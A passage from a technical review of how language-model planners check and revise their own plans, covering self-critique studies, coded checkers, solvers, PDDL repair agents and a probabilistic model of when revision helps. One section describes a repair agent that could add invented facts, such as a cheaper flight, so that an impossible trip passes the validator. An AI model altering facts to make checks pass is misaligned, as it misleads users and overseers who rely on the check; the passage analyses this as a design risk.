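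Earlier papers reported large gains from having a model review and revise its own answers, but their experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. With this help, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but without it the score fell to 38.1%. GPT-4, also without this help, was tested on 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Its score fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two, a total loss of 13 answers.

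Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent gains from self-correction came from better instructions. On a writing task with required concepts, self-correction raised the score from 53 to 61, but the review prompt explained the requirements more fully than the original prompt. When the researchers put the fuller explanation in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 82, and self-correction lowered this to 75. The same could happen with a travel planner. If only the review prompt mentions the rule against repeating restaurants, the review will seem to improve the plans, but stating the rule at the start might work better.

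### Testing the skills separately

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested the parts of the procedure separately. They gave GPT-4 four kinds of problem, 100 of each: Blocksworld; Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same puzzle with misleading words; the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24; and graph colouring, where linked points must have different colours. The table shows the percentage solved. In the last three columns, a reliable program judged every answer.

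| | One attempt | Self-critique | Program says only "wrong" | Program names first error | Up to 25 fresh attempts, no critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 44 |

To test judging, Stechly and colleagues showed GPT-4 plans and answers of known quality. It accepted 19% of the invalid Blocksworld plans, far fewer than the 84% in the earlier experiment, but many of these plans were random or deliberately broken. When GPT-4 judged its own plans that contained an impossible action, it missed 15 out of 40. In graph colouring it made the opposite mistake and rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. Self-critique could lower the score from 16% to 2% because the loop kept throwing away correct answers.

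GPT-4 was much worse at diagnosing flawed plans than at rejecting them. Out of 100 prepared Blocksworld plans with an impossible action, it rejected 70 but correctly named the action and its unmet preconditions in only 8. It never did so for the 40 flawed plans it had written itself. An orchestrator could use such a critique to detect a flawed plan, but it would usually change the wrong part.

The researchers tested how well GPT-4 used criticism by keeping the judge reliable and varying the feedback GPT-4 received. They conclude that the amount of detail in the feedback hardly matters, and that most of the benefit comes from making many guesses and having a reliable judge pick out a correct one. In three of the four domains, fresh attempts without critique did best.

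The Blocksworld results only partly support this. GPT-4 solved 87% of problems when told the first error and 60% when told only that its plan was wrong, a gap too large to be chance. Valmeekam and colleagues had found a smaller difference in the same direction, 86% against 74% on 50 puzzles. Dai and colleagues' robots also benefited from detailed reports. Although GPT-4 could rarely produce a correct diagnosis, it could apparently use one in ordinary planning.

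Generating extra plans also requires a way to check which ones are correct. When Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 write 15 plans for each Blocksworld problem and took the most common one, it solved 42% of the problems, barely more than with one attempt.

### Checking one action at a time

The strongest reply came two years later from Google DeepMind. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave the model a procedure for checking a plan:

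1. The model reads the rules, some solved examples (usually 16) and the problem, and writes a plan.
2. In a new prompt, the same model takes each action in turn. It copies the action's preconditions from the rules, checks them against the current state, and writes out the state after the action.
3. It ends with one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the plan doesn't reach the goal.
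4. If the verdict is "correct", the loop ends. Otherwise the plan and the critique go into the prompt for the next plan, for up to ten revisions.

In an optional version, the model writes five separate critiques and the majority verdict counts.

The model is doing by hand what VAL does in code. If s(0) is the starting state and the plan consists of actions a(1) to a(T), then

s(t) = the state after a(t), provided that s(t−1) meets the preconditions of a(t)

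and the plan is valid if every action is possible and s(T) meets the goal. Writing out each state turns one hard judgement about the whole plan into a series of easy ones. The model no longer has to remember where every block is after eight moves, because it has just written it down.

In one example from the paper, the plan's ninth action picks up block b2 while b3 is on top of it. In its critique, the model correctly judged the plan invalid and identified this error. It then revised the plan to remove b3 first, but by then b5 was on top of b3, so the revised plan had the same kind of error one block higher. The model correctly diagnosed that error too.

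The table gives the percentage of problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved. In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages, and in Mini-Grid, a robot uses keys to get through rooms. The last column shows results from the same loop when VAL, rather than the model, checks the plans.

| | First plan | Self-critique | VAL as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 (89.3 with five votes) | 91.5 |
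| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 92.7 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 (37.8 with five votes) | 37.3 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | 95.0 |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9 | 32.8 | 38.8 |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7 | 75.2 | 79.8 |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7 | 43.5 | 52.3 |

The difference between the last two columns is roughly how much accuracy the model lost by misjudging its plans. On the smaller Blocksworld puzzles, self-critique achieved 86% of the gain that VAL made possible, or 95% with voting, compared with about 31% for GPT-4 in 2023. On harder Logistics it achieved 70%, but the model solved fewer than four in ten problems even with perfect verdicts, so its main difficulty there was writing a valid plan rather than recognising one. On harder Mini-Grid, self-critique achieved only 30% of the possible gain.

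GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved on the smaller Blocksworld puzzles, from 42.8% to 64.2% and from 68.0% to 89.5% respectively. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on Blocksworld, so the procedure seems to need a fairly capable model. The most common remaining error was approving invalid plans, the same error Valmeekam and colleagues had found. The models very rarely rejected valid plans.

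### How far the two sides disagree

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Self-critique improved Blocksworld results in 2023 too, and a reliable external checker did better in nearly every comparison on both sides. They disagree mainly about how much self-critique helps, which depends on the model, the wording of the check and the form of the rules.

Bohnet and colleagues tested how the wording of the critique prompt affects success by removing parts of it on 1,000 Blocksworld problems. With the complete instructions, success rose from 55.7% on the first attempt to 79.5%. It reached 74.4% without the rules in the prompt, and 64.0% when they also removed the three-part procedure but still asked the model to verify every action. When they asked only for a step-by-step review of the plan, success was 57.5%, barely above the first attempt.

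That last version used only about 3,400 model calls for the 1,000 problems, so at most about 70 problems can have reached the limit of ten revisions. Since 425 final plans were wrong, the model must have approved most of the wrong ones.

Stechly and colleagues had already asked GPT-4 to think step by step while checking. It accepted fewer invalid Blocksworld plans (8%, down from 19%) but rejected more valid ones (24%, up from 15%), and the overall success rate was about the same (53%, compared with 55%). A general request to reason carefully was not enough in either group's experiments.

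The form of the rules mattered as well. When Bohnet and colleagues reran the older prompts with Gemini 1.5 Pro, self-critique changed the result as follows:

| Rules and plans written in | Simple check | Check with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 18.5% → 19.2% | 20.3% → 29.7% |
| PDDL, the formal planning language | 40.3% → 47.3% | 39.2% → 65.0% |

With the simple English prompt, the newer model gained almost nothing, so GPT-4's age can't fully explain the earlier failures. This is a problem for travel planners, whose users write in English and don't supply a formal list of preconditions.

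A later experiment supports the same conclusion. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) described planning tasks to agents in English but kept the formal rules hidden. Agents carried out their plans one action at a time, and an impossible action ended the run. In one version, a second call to the same model acted as a critic, reviewing every action before the agent could take it. Impossible actions ended 66% of runs with the critic and 67% without it. Because every rejected proposal used up a call, 15% of runs with the critic hit the call limit, compared with 0.6% without it.

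The critic didn't help GPT-4o, one of the four models in that experiment, although GPT-4o had gained 21 points with the DeepMind procedure. This is probably because the critic often lacked information about the current state. The environment confirmed each action without describing the result, the critic couldn't request a description, and the agents requested one only once every two runs on average. The DeepMind prompt, by contrast, requires the model to work out the state after every action.

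Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also included ten tasks with no valid plan, like the $900 trip when the cheapest flight costs $410. Across all methods, the systems recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts, or 9%, and the version with the critic never did. They wrongly gave up only once in 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks. The four models were older ones that don't reason at length before they answer, so current models may do better.

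### Constraints that nobody states

With newer models, too, self-critique works best when the constraints are explicit and easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, 2026) tested this on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. After a second look, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. Across the five models, the second look turned at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong.

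On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how checkable each BBEH task was. Tasks rated more checkable tended to show larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match).

The budget of the $900 trip resembles a SAT clause. The user states the limit, the plan contains the prices, and checking the budget only requires adding them up. TravelPlanner's commonsense constraints are often just as easy to check once stated. For example, a model can find a repeated restaurant by reading down the list. But a model asked to review a plan "for problems" must first think of the rule. To check a hotel's minimum stay, it also needs the hotel's entry, and the orchestrator may have received only the price.

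Writing the constraints down first seems to help. *Constraint-aware Path Planning from Natural Language Instructions Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a route planner in which the model checks its routes against a structured statement of the problem. In 800 runs with this check, 95.4% of the routes were valid, compared with 85.6% without it. Route planning is closer to trip planning than stacking blocks is, but a developer can still list all of its constraints.

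For travel planning, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. *VeriTrip* (2026), a benchmark for travel-planning agents, scores plans on commonsense constraints that the agents' instructions don't mention. In some of its case studies, agents found a detail that didn't meet all the constraints and put it in the plan when they should have searched again. It is unclear from these cases whether the agents overlooked the mismatch or noticed it and carried on, and the two failures need different remedies.

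A developer could therefore write TravelPlanner's eight commonsense rules into the check and have the model apply them to each day of the trip. The same rules should also go into the first prompt, according to Huang and colleagues' argument. If a rule is precise enough to write down, a program can often check it more reliably than the model can.

### Do reasoning models notice more?

The early experiments used models that answered almost immediately. Newer models plan far better because they reason at length first and can correct mistakes along the way. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models without tools 360 hard planning problems, some of which need plans hundreds of steps long. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program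 solved 234. GPT-4's failures on five-block puzzles are therefore a poor guide to what current models can plan.

The 2026 results are mixed on whether another round of self-critique helps such models. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models, including several trained for reasoning. Asking for a revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a reading test, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which tests reasoning about causes. The reasoning models gained in some cases. On GSM8K, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved by 6.5 points and spoiled only 4.2% of its correct answers. Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31, though about half of its reasoning hit a length limit before it finished. A model that is already right more than 90% of the time has far more correct answers to spoil than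 errors to fix.

Some of the large gains in such tests may have little to do with noticing errors. Zhang's largest reported gain on GSM8K is Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 17.4% to 43.0%, but that model normally scores far above 17.4%. A possible explanation, from *The Calibration Floor* (2026), is that a second attempt sometimes just puts the answer in a form that the scoring program can read.

Reasoning models had no advantage in an experiment that tested only diagnosis and revision. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for trick questions that met explicit rules. The models had to invent the questions in half of the sessions and find existing ones in the other half. Three of the eight models served as judges. Each model was told which of its questions had failed, so it only had to explain why and try again.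 The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed second attempts broke the same kind of rule as before. The figure was 89% when models tried again without explaining the failure, so the explanations made little difference. Some repetition is inevitable if one kind of fault is very common, and the judges agreed only moderately with human reviewers. Still, the models often broke the same rule again even when they had the rules and a correct verdict in front of them.

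Models can also correct an error without pointing it out. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 models working on mathematics problems. The final answer was right in 55–78% of cases even though the error remained in the reasoning, while the models explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10% of its mistakes on mathematics problems but corrected 61% over repeated rounds of reflection. An orchestrator that re-plans only after an explicit verdict of "invalid" would miss these corrections. Always asking for a revision would allow them, but at the risk of spoiling good plans.

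Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to solve 115 of the 360 planning problems that Corrêa and colleagues set. VAL identified those failures, and the experiment didn't test whether the model could have identified them itself.

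## What do coded checkers and solvers add?

With a coded checker, an orchestrator can test a plan without relying on a model's judgement, and a solver can also produce the plan. On TravelPlanner, one solver-based system reached a final pass rate of 93.9%, but its developers knew the benchmark's constraints in advance. ATLAS, a team of agents that has to work out the constraints for itself, reached 35.0% on the test set. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be in identifying the constraints, and checkers and solvers can only apply the ones they are given.

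### A checker that sends the plan back

In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a design called LLM-Modulo, in which a model suggests plans and separate critics test them. With coded critics, it works like this:

1. The model reads the request and writes a complete plan.
2. Each critic tests one kind of constraint. For the $900 trip, one would add up the prices and another would look up the hotel's minimum stay.
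3. If a critic objects, its objection goes into the next prompt, for example that the total is $920 and the limit $900. The model then writes another plan.
4. The loop ends when every critic approves or the rounds run out.

Any plan that passes the critics meets every constraint they test, if their code and data are correct. But the loop may never produce such a plan, because the model still has to generate the candidate plans, and a change that satisfies one constraint can violate another.

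The design combines re-planning with a checker, and the Blocksworld experiments with VAL show how to separate their effects. Using VAL instead of GPT-4 to judge the plans raised the success rate by 33 points. The loop was otherwise the same, so the gain came from the checker.

### A solver that finds the plan

In the second arrangement, the model only translates. It turns the request into variables, possible values and constraints, and a solver searches for values that satisfy them all. The $900 trip becomes

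flight ∈ {420, 380}, hotel ∈ {300}, meals ∈ {200}

flight + hotel + meals ≤ 900

and the solver returns the $380 flight. If the cheapest flight cost $410, the solver would report that no combination works. That answer is a proof, whereas a model that gives up may just have missed something. But the proof covers only the options in the list. If the flight specialist had reported only the $420 flight, the solver would declare a perfectly possible trip impossible.

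Hao and colleagues used GPT-4 and an SMT solver, which handles logic and arithmetic together, to build the system that scored 93.9%. By comparison, TravelPlanner's original GPT-4-Turbo agent scored 0.6%, according to *TREK* (2026), which presents a newer travel benchmark. When the first translation is right, the solver needs no re-planning, so this kind of gain comes from the solver and the constraints that people supplied.

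Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, object that such a score depends on knowing the benchmark's constraints and evaluation metrics beforehand. This objection is serious for a general travel assistant, whose users will want things that no developer has listed, but it matters less for a company that sells one kind of trip and knows its own rules. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest*, add that solver-based methods often extract the wrong information from ordinary language. Even when these methods extract the right information, users may have to reword a request several times if no plan can satisfy it.

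### ATLAS: finding the constraints first

ATLAS makes finding the constraints part of the task. It has five agents:

- The search agent looks up flights, hotels and so on, and records the options.
- The constraint manager lists the rules, including those in the request, those in the search results (such as a minimum stay) and those of common sense.
- The planner picks from the options.
- The checker compares the plan with the list and returns one of three verdicts: valid, invalid or unsatisfiable.
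- The search advisor works out what information is missing.

The checker returns an invalid plan to the planner with the reasons it failed, for up to three checks per search. If the plan still fails, or the checker finds that the available options can't satisfy the constraints, the search advisor recommends a new search. In one example, no room in the chosen cities was both private and open to young children, so the advisor suggested trying another city. ATLAS could also search again if it had found only the $420 flight, while a solver on its own would stop.

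The checker in ATLAS is a language model, not code, although the paper uses formal vocabulary. Choi and colleagues leave adding a solver to future work. Their results show what a language model can achieve as a checker when it works from an explicit list of constraints. The table shows how the final pass rate with Gemini 2.5 Pro changed on the 180 validation trips.

| Version | Final pass rate |
|---|---|
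| One search, no checks | 17.8% |
| One search, 1 check | 29.4% |
| One search, up to 3 checks | 31.1% |
| One search, up to 5 checks | 32.2% |
| Up to 3 checks per search, 1 further search | 40.6% |
| Up to 3 checks per search, up to 3 further searches | 42.8% |
| Up to 3 checks per search, up to 5 further searches | 44.4% |

Checking and revising added about 13 points, nearly all of them in the first round. (The gain is closer to 11 points measured from the 20.6% the paper gives elsewhere for a version without checks.) Searching again added another 13. Both gains come from re-planning, in the sense that the system changed its approach after an attempt was judged to have failed. But the versions with more rounds also had more attempts, and Choi and colleagues didn't test whether fresh attempts would have done as well.

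Switching off the constraint manager lowered the full system's score from 44.4% to 30.0%, so the list of rules mattered about as much as the further searches. Even with the manager on, the list lacked some rules. Two of the most common remaining errors were repeated restaurants and plans that combined flights with the traveller's own car. Choi and colleagues regard the rules against these as quirks of the benchmark. When they gave the constraint manager both rules, the score rose to 59.4%, a slightly bigger gain than from the further searches.

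On the 1,000 test trips, ATLAS scored 35.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the best alternative scored 22.7%. With Claude Sonnet 4, ATLAS scored 18.0% and the best alternative scored 12.1%. These leads are too large to be luck in a sample of this size. But with Gemini, ATLAS scored 9 points lower on the test set than on the validation set, while none of the alternatives dropped by more than about 2 points. The design of ATLAS may have been partly tuned to the validation trips.

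The abstract also reports an 84% pass rate in a more realistic setting, where the agents searched the live web. That figure measures something different, because after each plan the researchers told the system which constraints it had broken, and the system tried again.

| | First plan | After one report | After two reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 3.9% | 17.2% | 27.2% |
| ReAct (search, then plan) | 21.1% | 51.7% | 58.9% |
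| ATLAS | 26.1% | 69.4% | 83.9% |

ATLAS's own checker had already run before the results in the first column were measured, so most of the 84% comes from re-planning after someone else had found the faults. ATLAS did make better use of those fault reports than the other two systems. But a traveller who doesn't know which constraints a plan breaks can't supply such reports, and would be left with the 26%. The live version also dropped the constraints on room types and house rules, because ordinary web searches rarely return that information.

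### The best scores on TravelPlanner

We can't name a best TravelPlanner score for 2026 because the systems ran under such different conditions. An older result shows how much this matters. *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a manager that splits the trip among executors, much like an orchestrator with specialists. Using GPT-4 and hints about the benchmark's unusual rules, the method scored 42.7% on 308 test trips. When Choi and colleagues ran it without those hints on all 1,000 test trips, it scored 21.1%, even though they used the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro.

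Among the 2026 systems, *HiMAP-Travel* has the highest final pass rate, 78.3%, but only on easy requests. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* reports that adding a refining step raised the final pass rate from 25% to 35% in one test and from 20% to 45% in another. In the first test, the share of individual commonsense constraints met fell from 88.9% to 81.1%, so the refining step fixed some plans but introduced errors in others.

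Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), in *State-Centric Decision Process*, report that 93.8% of their system's plans met all the user-stated constraints, against 74.4% for ATLAS. These figures leave out the commonsense constraints, so they are not final pass rates. Their agent writes each constraint as a separate condition, such as staying within budget, and can't move on until the condition holds. If it keeps failing at the same condition, it replaces the rest of the plan. A language model does the checking, so the result supports frequent, specific checks rather than coded ones.

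Yuan and colleagues report a gain of 6.67% over earlier methods. Their system plans transport, meals, attractions and accommodation separately, then checks constraints that span several of them, such as the budget. If a combination fails, the system records it so that it can't recur, and sends the violation back to the parts involved. This record should prevent the kind of repetition common in the multi-agent logs.

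None of these 2026 figures matches the solver's 93.9%. A fair comparison would give the solver only the constraints that a model extracted from the request and the search results.

### An orchestrator that repairs the problem description

The third arrangement uses a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Its input is in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description has two parts. The domain defines the possible actions, and the problem lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. An action for checking into a hotel might look like this:

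```text
(:action check-in
  :parameters (?h - hotel ?c - city)
  :precondition (and (traveller-in ?c) (located ?h ?c))
  :effect (staying-at ?h))
```

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write PDDL, because writing it by hand takes expertise. An orchestrator turns the user's request into a structured summary and then into PDDL. A planner looks for a plan, and a validator such as VAL reports errors. The orchestrator reads the logs and picks a repair agent, such as one that fixes syntax or one that looks for missing constraints, or writes instructions for a new agent if none fits. The chosen agent edits the PDDL and the planner runs again, for up to four rounds. Another agent then translates the plan into ordinary language.

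Here the system revises the problem description, and the planner then produces a new plan from it. The table compares the system's results with those of the same model working alone, averaged over three runs of 50 problems each.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | With the PDDL system | Gemini 3 Flash alone | With the PDDL system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
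| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Logistics in disguise | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Scheduling meetings | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Travelling to meet friends | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

GPT-5.4's gains on the first four tasks are very large, but its starting point is suspiciously low. On its own, it averaged 28% on these tasks, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4 possibly scored so low because it answered with little or no reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash was already close to perfect and gained nothing. A planner may therefore add little on puzzles of this size when the model can already solve them by reasoning.

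Translating problems into PDDL can also lower accuracy. On difficult instances of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% on its own but only 20% when it translated them into PDDL. GPT-5-mini improved with translation on the same puzzle, from about 13% to 34%.

La Malfa and colleagues don't report results for a version that keeps the planner but never repairs the PDDL, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the repairs. Removing the agent with custom instructions hardly changed the success rates, which suggests that the standard repairs were enough.

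The $900 budget is hard for this approach to handle because Fast Downward, the planner that the repair agents mostly write for, doesn't support general numeric variables, such as the money left after each booking. It does support action costs, so it could look for the cheapest trip, and another program could compare the total with $900.

### A small model as the orchestrator

In the PDDL system, a large model reads the logs at every round to choose the next repair agent. *Training the Orchestrator* (Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the large model with HALO, which combines three fixed rules with a small trained model. HALO calls a drafting agent if there is no PDDL yet, calls the syntax agent if there is a syntax error, and stops if the validator accepts the plan. These rules settle about a third of the decisions, and the small model, Llama-3-8B, makes the rest by choosing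 one of 21 agents.

Mangannavar and colleagues trained it on runs orchestrated by GPT-5-mini, keeping only those that ended in a plan the validator accepted. They reworded and filtered these runs into about 12,000 to 15,000 examples, each pairing a situation with the agent GPT-5-mini chose. Because they used the validator to select the runs, nobody had to label the right repair.

| | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | HALO |
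|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench (classic planning puzzles): success | 91.6% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| PlanBench: model calls per task | 4.8 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Natural Plan (meetings and trips): success | 51.5% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| Natural Plan: model calls per task | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3.2 |

HALO's success rates may not be comparable with those of the four baselines. The baseline rates match, to the decimal, averages from La Malfa and colleagues' paper, where a language model compared each plan with a reference answer. HALO's rate is the share of problems for which the validator accepts the plan when checking it against PDDL that HALO itself wrote. If Mangannavar and colleagues reused the older figures, HALO's 37-point lead over GPT-5-mini on Natural Plan may mostly reflect an easier test.

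The cost comparison has a similar problem. The paper puts HALO at $0.004 per task and GPT-5-mini at $0.18 or more, about 45 times as much. But according to the appendix, GPT-5-mini's figure includes the repair agents' calls, while HALO's covers only the small orchestrator. The number of model calls fell by about half, which is a better guide to the savings.

The idea is still promising, because when a log shows what went wrong, choosing the repair can become routine enough for rules and a small model to handle. For the $920 trip, the log would need to show that the budget was the problem.

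### Search against the model's own plan

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating what a planner adds. Ordinary code translates the list of available tools into PDDL, with each tool's required inputs as preconditions and its outputs as effects. A language model only states which results the user wants, and a search program finds the shortest sequence of tool calls that produces them.

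If a user wants Monday's weather for Paris and Nice, and Tuesday's for Nice, the search returns five steps: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. The search tracks only whether coordinates are available, not which city they belong to, because the values are unknown until the tools run. During the run, a model adds a second city lookup and date lookup, and a program checks that they don't break the plan. The model can't invent an input such as a latitude, since every value must come from the conversation, an earlier result or a preset default. If a call fails, the search runs again.

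Shrestha and colleagues measured the value of the search by having the model write the plan instead and leaving everything else unchanged. They ran each task three times. The table shows the results with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model.

| Benchmark | Ordinary tool-calling agent | Model writes the plan | Search finds the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox (phone functions) | 52.3 | 64.4 | 81.2 |
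| ComplexFuncBench (travel bookings) | 47.6 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| BFCL (conversations with several requests) | 34.0 | 42.0 | 52.0 |
| τ²-bench (retail customer service) | 47.4 | 53.5 | 61.4 |

Both planning versions could re-plan after a failure, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the search. The difference between the first two columns comes from the rest of the system, which includes re-planning and the checks on inputs and results. The experiment doesn't show how much of that second difference is due to re-planning.

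The model was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it could repair an invalid plan only once. A second invalid plan ended the turn, which happened in 23% of turns with gpt-oss-20b. But on tasks where the model never reached this limit, search still led by about 10 points. Many of the model's valid plans contained extra steps or changed a phone setting at the wrong moment.

With GPT-5 mini, only 4% of turns ended in an invalid plan, and the advantage of search shrank to 2 to 5 points on the four benchmarks. Only the ToolSandbox difference was clearly more than noise. A simpler program that traces which tool supplies which input achieved most of the benefit, scoring 78.1 on ToolSandbox. Full search helped mainly where one action can undo another, as when a step switches off a setting that a later step needs.

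For the $900 trip, this planner would ensure that all three prices were available before anything added them up. It wouldn't detect that they total $920, because it doesn't check the values.

### What a coded check leaves out

A checker tests only the constraints that someone has written down. None of TravelPlanner's 13 kinds of constraint covers opening hours, so a program that tested all of them would approve dinner at a restaurant that closes before the flight lands.

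Even a written constraint may be wrong. In the multi-city trip task, the reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only in the city of departure. A planner given this reading will find a plan that fully satisfies it but is wrong by the benchmark. Similarly, if a model writes the budget into the PDDL as $1,000, the validator will accept the $920 trip.

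Repairing the PDDL adds a further risk, because a repair agent can make an impossible problem solvable by changing the facts. One of HALO's agents adds missing facts that the planner needs to find a solution. Its instructions allow only facts that must be true according to the request, but a language model decides which facts qualify. If the cheapest flight cost $410, a mistaken repair could add a cheaper one, and the validator would accept the result. A safer design would let the agents correct the translation but not change the prices or the budget.

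Preferences are harder still, because they are a matter of degree. Several of the repair agents' prompts turn phrases such as "would rather not" into hard constraints. Suppose the $380 flight leaves at six in the morning and the traveller would rather not fly early. As a hard constraint, that preference rules out the only affordable flight, and the planner reports that no trip is possible. A solver could instead treat an early departure as an extra cost, but then someone has to decide how much more the traveller would pay for a later flight.

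## When does another round of checking and revising help?

Another round helps when revision repairs more bad plans than it spoils good ones. That depends on how often the checker and the reviser make mistakes and on how good the plans already are. When a strong planner has produced mostly good plans, even a low rate of mistaken revisions can spoil more plans than the round repairs.

Five numbers describe a round:

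- p, the chance that the current plan is valid
- a, the chance that the checker accepts a bad plan
- b, the chance that the checker rejects a good plan
- r, the chance that revision fixes a bad plan
- h, the chance that revision spoils a good plan

The system revises only the plans that the checker rejects. A good plan is lost if the checker rejects it and the reviser then spoils it, which has probability bh. A bad plan becomes valid if the checker rejects it and the reviser fixes it, which has probability (1 − a)r. After one round, the chance of a valid plan is therefore

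p(1 − bh) + (1 − p)(1 − a)r

and the round helps only if (1 − p)(1 − a)r is greater than pbh.

Suppose the checker misses 30% of invalid plans (a = 0.3) and rejects 20% of valid ones (b = 0.2). Of the plans the checker rejects, the reviser fixes 40% of the invalid ones (r = 0.4) and spoils 50% of the valid ones (h = 0.5). If a planner gets 50 of 100 plans right, the round fixes 14 and spoils 5, leaving 59 valid. If a better planner gets 80 right, the same checker and reviser fix 5.6 and spoil 8 on average, leaving 77.6 valid. Fixes and spoiled plans balance when the planner gets a fraction 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.10), or about 74%, of its plans right.

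Zhang's test of Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, the reading test, shows the effect in real data. The model reconsidered all its answers, without a checker to select the doubtful ones. It fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by about a point because it had started at 89%, above the balance point for those rates, r / (r + h), which is 87%.

The formula assumes that the rates stay constant and that the checker's and reviser's errors in each round are independent of their earlier ones. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. A checker that overlooks a hotel's minimum stay once will probably overlook it again, and the reviser tends to fix the easiest faults first. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a small model working on school mathematics problems fixed 41.5% of its wrong answers in the first round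 and 3.2% in the fifth.

### Repeating the round

If the system rechecks every plan in every round and the rates stay constant, the share of valid plans in the example approaches 74%, whether it started at 50% or 80%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived such a limit for models that repeatedly reconsider their answers. They predicted each model's accuracy over five rounds from its fix and spoil rates in a single round, and the predictions closely matched the results. With a perfect checker, nothing gets spoiled, so accuracy rises towards 100%.

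Most planning loops, however, stop at the first approval, so later rounds revise only the plans the checker rejected. For the 80% planner, the checker approves 70 of 100 plans in the first round and sends back 30. After revision, fewer than half of those 30 are valid. A second round on them alone fixes 4.6 and spoils 1.4, which brings the total to 80.8 valid plans, slightly more than the 80 the planner began with. A round of revision can therefore help the plans that are probably bad even if it harms the average plan.

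### Deciding plan by plan

Wu and colleagues base their stopping rule on the chance that the particular plan in hand is valid, given the checker's verdicts so far. They call this the belief. Their model has the same four error rates, but they write ρ0 and ρ1 for a and b, and α and β for r and h. One more repair is expected to change the chance of a valid plan by

gain = (1 − belief) · α − belief · β

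so the system should repair only while the belief is below α / (α + β). With the illustrative rates above, this threshold is 0.44. If the checker rejects a plan from the 50% planner, the chance that the plan is valid drops to 22%, and the system should repair it. If the checker rejects a plan from the 80% planner, the chance is still 53%, and the system should deliver the plan despite the rejection. The rule looks only one round ahead, so it misses the small gain that two rounds would bring.

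In their experiments, Wu and colleagues have the checker judge each plan eight times and use the votes to update the belief by Bayes' rule. They estimate the checker's error rates from repeated votes, without knowing which answers are right. For the reviser's rates, they use up to 300 pairs of answers from before and after repair, with each answer labelled right or wrong.

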